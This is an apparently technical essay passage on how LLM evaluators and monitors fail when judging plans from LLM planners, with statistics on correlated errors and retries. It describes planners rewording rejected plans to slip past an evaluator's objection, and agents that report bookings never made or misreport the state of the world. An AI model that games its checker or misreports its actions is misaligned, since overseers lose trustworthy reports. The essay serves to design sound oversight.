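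Choosing a second evaluator from a different provider does not seem to make it more independent. Frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, and those from the same provider 0.40. Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim calculate that *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Their ten open-weight judges are equivalent to about 3.5, so even a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judges.

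Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

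Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks that answer as right. An evaluator that has wrongly learned that a direct road runs from A to C will likewise accept a plan that uses it.

Shared errors also appear in other settings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and a different kind of automatic judge tend to be wrong in the same places. It lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training, but can't separate their effects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

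At least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so giving every evaluator a veto could allow a single correct objection to stop a flawed plan that a majority would have accepted. But if 15 evaluators each independently rejected 5% of sound plans, their combined vetoes would block 54% of them. It might be more practical to send disputed plans to the dispatcher with the objections.

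### Retries

Many systems have the planner generate another plan after a rejection. This is harmless with a sound validator, but with a fallible evaluator, each new attempt is another chance to accept a bad plan.

Suppose the road to C is gone, so that no valid plan exists, and the evaluator accepts 5% of flawed plans. A system that stops after one rejection will usually fail loudly, by reporting the failure to the dispatcher. But if the system keeps retrying, the chance that the evaluator rejects 20 independent attempts in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, it accepts a plan that can't work, so retrying makes a silent failure much more likely.

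For a miss rate *m* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one mistaken acceptance is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ:

| Attempts | Miss rate 0.5% | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |

GPT-5's miss rate in the test by Ramani and colleagues falls in the first column. If even GPT-5 judged 20 attempts at each impossible task, it would accept a flawed plan for about one task in ten.

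Real attempts are not independent. A planner may keep producing the same plan, and an evaluator that has rejected it once will probably reject it again, which makes retries less dangerous than the table suggests. Feedback can make them more dangerous. If the evaluator rejects a plan because no road joins A and C, the planner may write "take the usual route to C" instead, which avoids the objection even though the parcel still can't get there.

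Impossible tasks are the extreme case. Suppose a task is so hard that only 1% of the planner's attempts are valid, and the evaluator accepts every valid plan and 5% of the flawed ones. Then 83% of the plans it accepts are flawed. If half of the attempts are valid, 5% of the accepted plans are flawed. An evaluator that seems reliable on routine deliveries can therefore be nearly useless on difficult ones, where the dispatcher needs it most.

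In practice, a planner can retry many times. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* by Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had 180 seconds to solve each of 102 block-stacking tasks, and started over whenever a validator rejected its plan. It failed on 37 tasks, typically after 15 attempts. All of these failures were loud because the validator was sound. If the evaluator had instead accepted 5% of flawed plans, it would have had a 54% chance of accepting at least one flawed plan in 15 independent attempts at a task, and about 20 of the 37 failures would have become silent.

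### Comparing expected and observed effects

An accepted plan can still be wrong, so a system should also check what happens when an agent carries it out. Shakey's triangle tables did this with facts from the robot's formal model. A current method has a language model describe in ordinary words what each action should achieve.

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making agents cheaper to run. An agent that checks the result of each action before choosing the next can respond to what happened, but the model has to process the whole history every time. Choosing up to five actions at once is cheaper, but the later actions depend on results that aren't known yet. The method therefore attaches an expectation to each action, such as "the cup is in the oven", and another program compares it with the actual result. The agent continues to the next action if they match;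 otherwise, it discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan from the current situation.

They tested three versions in two text-based simulations and in EB-Habitat, a simulated home that the agent sees through images. Scores run from 0 to 100, averaged over several models:

| How the agent acts | ALFWorld (text) | ScienceWorld (text) | EB-Habitat (images) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
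| One action at a time | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 1 |
| Up to five at once, no checks | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 | 0.38–0.57 |
| Up to five at once, with checks | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 | 0.65–0.71 |

In one ScienceWorld task, the agent tried to put a glass cup into a closed oven. Without checks, it then switched on the empty oven and continued its plan, but with checks it stopped after the failed move and replanned.

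The simulator returned an error message for that failure, so a simpler agent could have stopped there. Zhu and colleagues also tested such an agent, using one model in each environment, and it scored 3.7 points lower than theirs in ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower in ScienceWorld. A plausible reason is that some actions fail without an error message, and an agent can notice that something is missing only if it has stated what it expected.

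The comparison was nearly perfect for text, judged against labels from two graduate students. For images, where a language model made the comparison, precision was 89% and recall 87%. A wrong "mismatch" makes the agent replan unnecessarily, while a wrong "match" lets it continue on a false assumption, although a later check may still stop it.

A report in words can include facts that a fixed list leaves out. At the low bridge, Shakey's method would have sent the truck forward again, because its table had no entry for height. If the driver reports "bridge ahead, clearance 3.2 metres", a language model can use that sentence to plan a detour, even though nobody had thought of bridges beforehand. The model may still fail to use the sentence, so the system needs a limit on repeated failures.

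A monitor that checks only whether each step had its expected effect can't detect a step missing from the plan, such as unloading a parcel. It also has to compare the final situation with the original request, not just with the plan.

Zhu and colleagues point out that their check comes after the action, so it can't prevent an irreversible mistake. This is a good reason to put reversible steps first. Suppose a traveller needs a non-refundable £300 flight and a hotel room with free cancellation, and there is a 10% chance that the hotel is full. Booking the flight first loses £30 on average. Booking the room first avoids that loss, and if the flight is sold out, the traveller can cancel the room for free. For irreversible steps, the system can set a stopping condition in advance. For example, the truck doesn't leave B until somebody has confirmed that the road to C is open.

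### Block-stacking with feedback at every step

More feedback doesn't necessarily produce better plans. Göbel and colleagues also let Claude Haiku 4.5 build its plans inside a simulator, where it could list the permitted actions, take one, look at the new state and start over when it seemed to be making no progress. With this help it solved 68 of the 102 tasks, compared with 65 when it wrote whole plans, but it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Fast Downward solved 87.

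A difference of three tasks in a single run could easily be luck, and a larger model might make better use of the simulator. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave the wrong kind of feedback. It confirmed that a move was allowed but didn't show whether the move brought the goal closer. A programming agent gets more help from a failed test, which shows that the program doesn't yet do what it should.

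On six tasks, the model working in the simulator declared that no solution existed and stopped early. This was a loud failure on at least four of them, since the same model found valid plans for those when it wrote them out in full. The other two were probably loud failures as well, because a block-stacking task with a consistent goal can always be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers.

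### An executor that fills the gaps

People often repair a plan as they carry it out. Given the plan "load, drive to C, unload", an experienced driver goes through B without being told. Language-model agents can do something similar, with the same benefits and a less obvious drawback.

*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel system in which Fast Downward makes the overall plan and a language-model agent makes the bookings. The plan might contain "book a flight" without naming a time or an airline, so the agent looks up what is available and chooses something that suits the later steps. The agent also has the traveller's budget, which the PDDL model lacks. If the planned hotel is too expensive, the agent books a cheaper one, which can keep the plan from failing.

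The agent can also fail to book anything, or report a booking it never made. Daneshi and colleagues treat both as simple failures and have the agent try again. They worry more about bookings that succeed but conflict with the plan. The agent may choose a different hotel, or book a taxi that arrives at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. A monitor checks for such conflicts after each booking. When times clash, the system removes the last booking and makes a new plan. When the agent booked something other than the planned item, the system keeps the booking. Another language-model agent then updates the PDDL file, and Fast Downward plans the rest of the trip around that booking.

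If the substitute in this last repair is a bad one, a validator will still accept the new plan, because the file it checks against now includes the mistake. The monitor may also be using false information, since Daneshi and colleagues warn that agents can misreport the state of the world. They present the system as a demonstration and give no success rates, so it shows that such repairs are possible but not how often they go wrong.

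Successful repairs can hide an error in the planning model. If the driver goes through B every time without reporting it, the parcels arrive and nobody notices that the model wrongly includes a direct road from A to C. The error surfaces only when the dispatcher relies on that road for something else, such as promising a delivery time. Similarly, an agent that keeps swapping hotels to stay within budget hides the fact that the model leaves out prices. Daneshi and colleagues suggest that the agent could propose changes to the planning model when it finds such a gap. At a minimum, it should record every substitution and send the record to the person who maintains the model.

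### Design requirements

A separated architecture needs a way to return no plan. The self-critique loop of Bohnet and colleagues lacks one, so after the tenth round it returns the latest plan even if the critic has just rejected it. This is convenient for measuring accuracy, but a user would receive a rejected plan with no warning. The system should also report what kind of failure occurred. Claiming that "no plan exists" requires a proof, while "no accepted plan after 20 attempts" means only that the search was unsuccessful. The wrong verdicts in the block-stacking simulator show a model claiming that no plan existed when it had only failed to find one.

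The person who decides should also see how many plans the evaluator rejected first. Suppose that 90% of tasks are solvable, that half of the planner's attempts at those are valid, and that the evaluator accepts every valid plan and 5% of flawed ones. Each rejection then halves the odds that the task is solvable at all, and the accepted plan becomes less trustworthy:

| Accepted on attempt | Chance that the plan is flawed |
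|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 85% |

The three plans might look equally convincing on the dispatcher's screen. The number of attempts is easy to display and helps the dispatcher decide which plans to read carefully. This is especially useful if the evaluator has already removed most of the flawed plans, because people become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. The evaluator's reasons for rejecting plans are also useful. If it rejected nine plans because of the road to C and accepted a tenth that also goes to C, the dispatcher knows to check that road.

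Developers need to test an evaluator on flaws that the planner makes in practice. Flaws from a benchmark or a random generator may be easier to find than those of a planner trained similarly to the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator misses 1% of ordinary flaws and 50% of flaws caused by an error that both models learned. Its miss rate is 1% on a test set with only ordinary flaws, but almost 11% in use if a fifth of the planner's flaws come from shared errors.

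Developers can collect the planner's own flawed plans by running it on tasks with a trusted formal model, or by keeping records of deliveries that failed. They need a fair number of these plans, because an evaluator that catches all 60 flawed plans in a test could still miss up to about 5% of flawed plans in general. At that rate, if the planner is allowed 20 retries, the evaluator would accept a plan for most impossible tasks.
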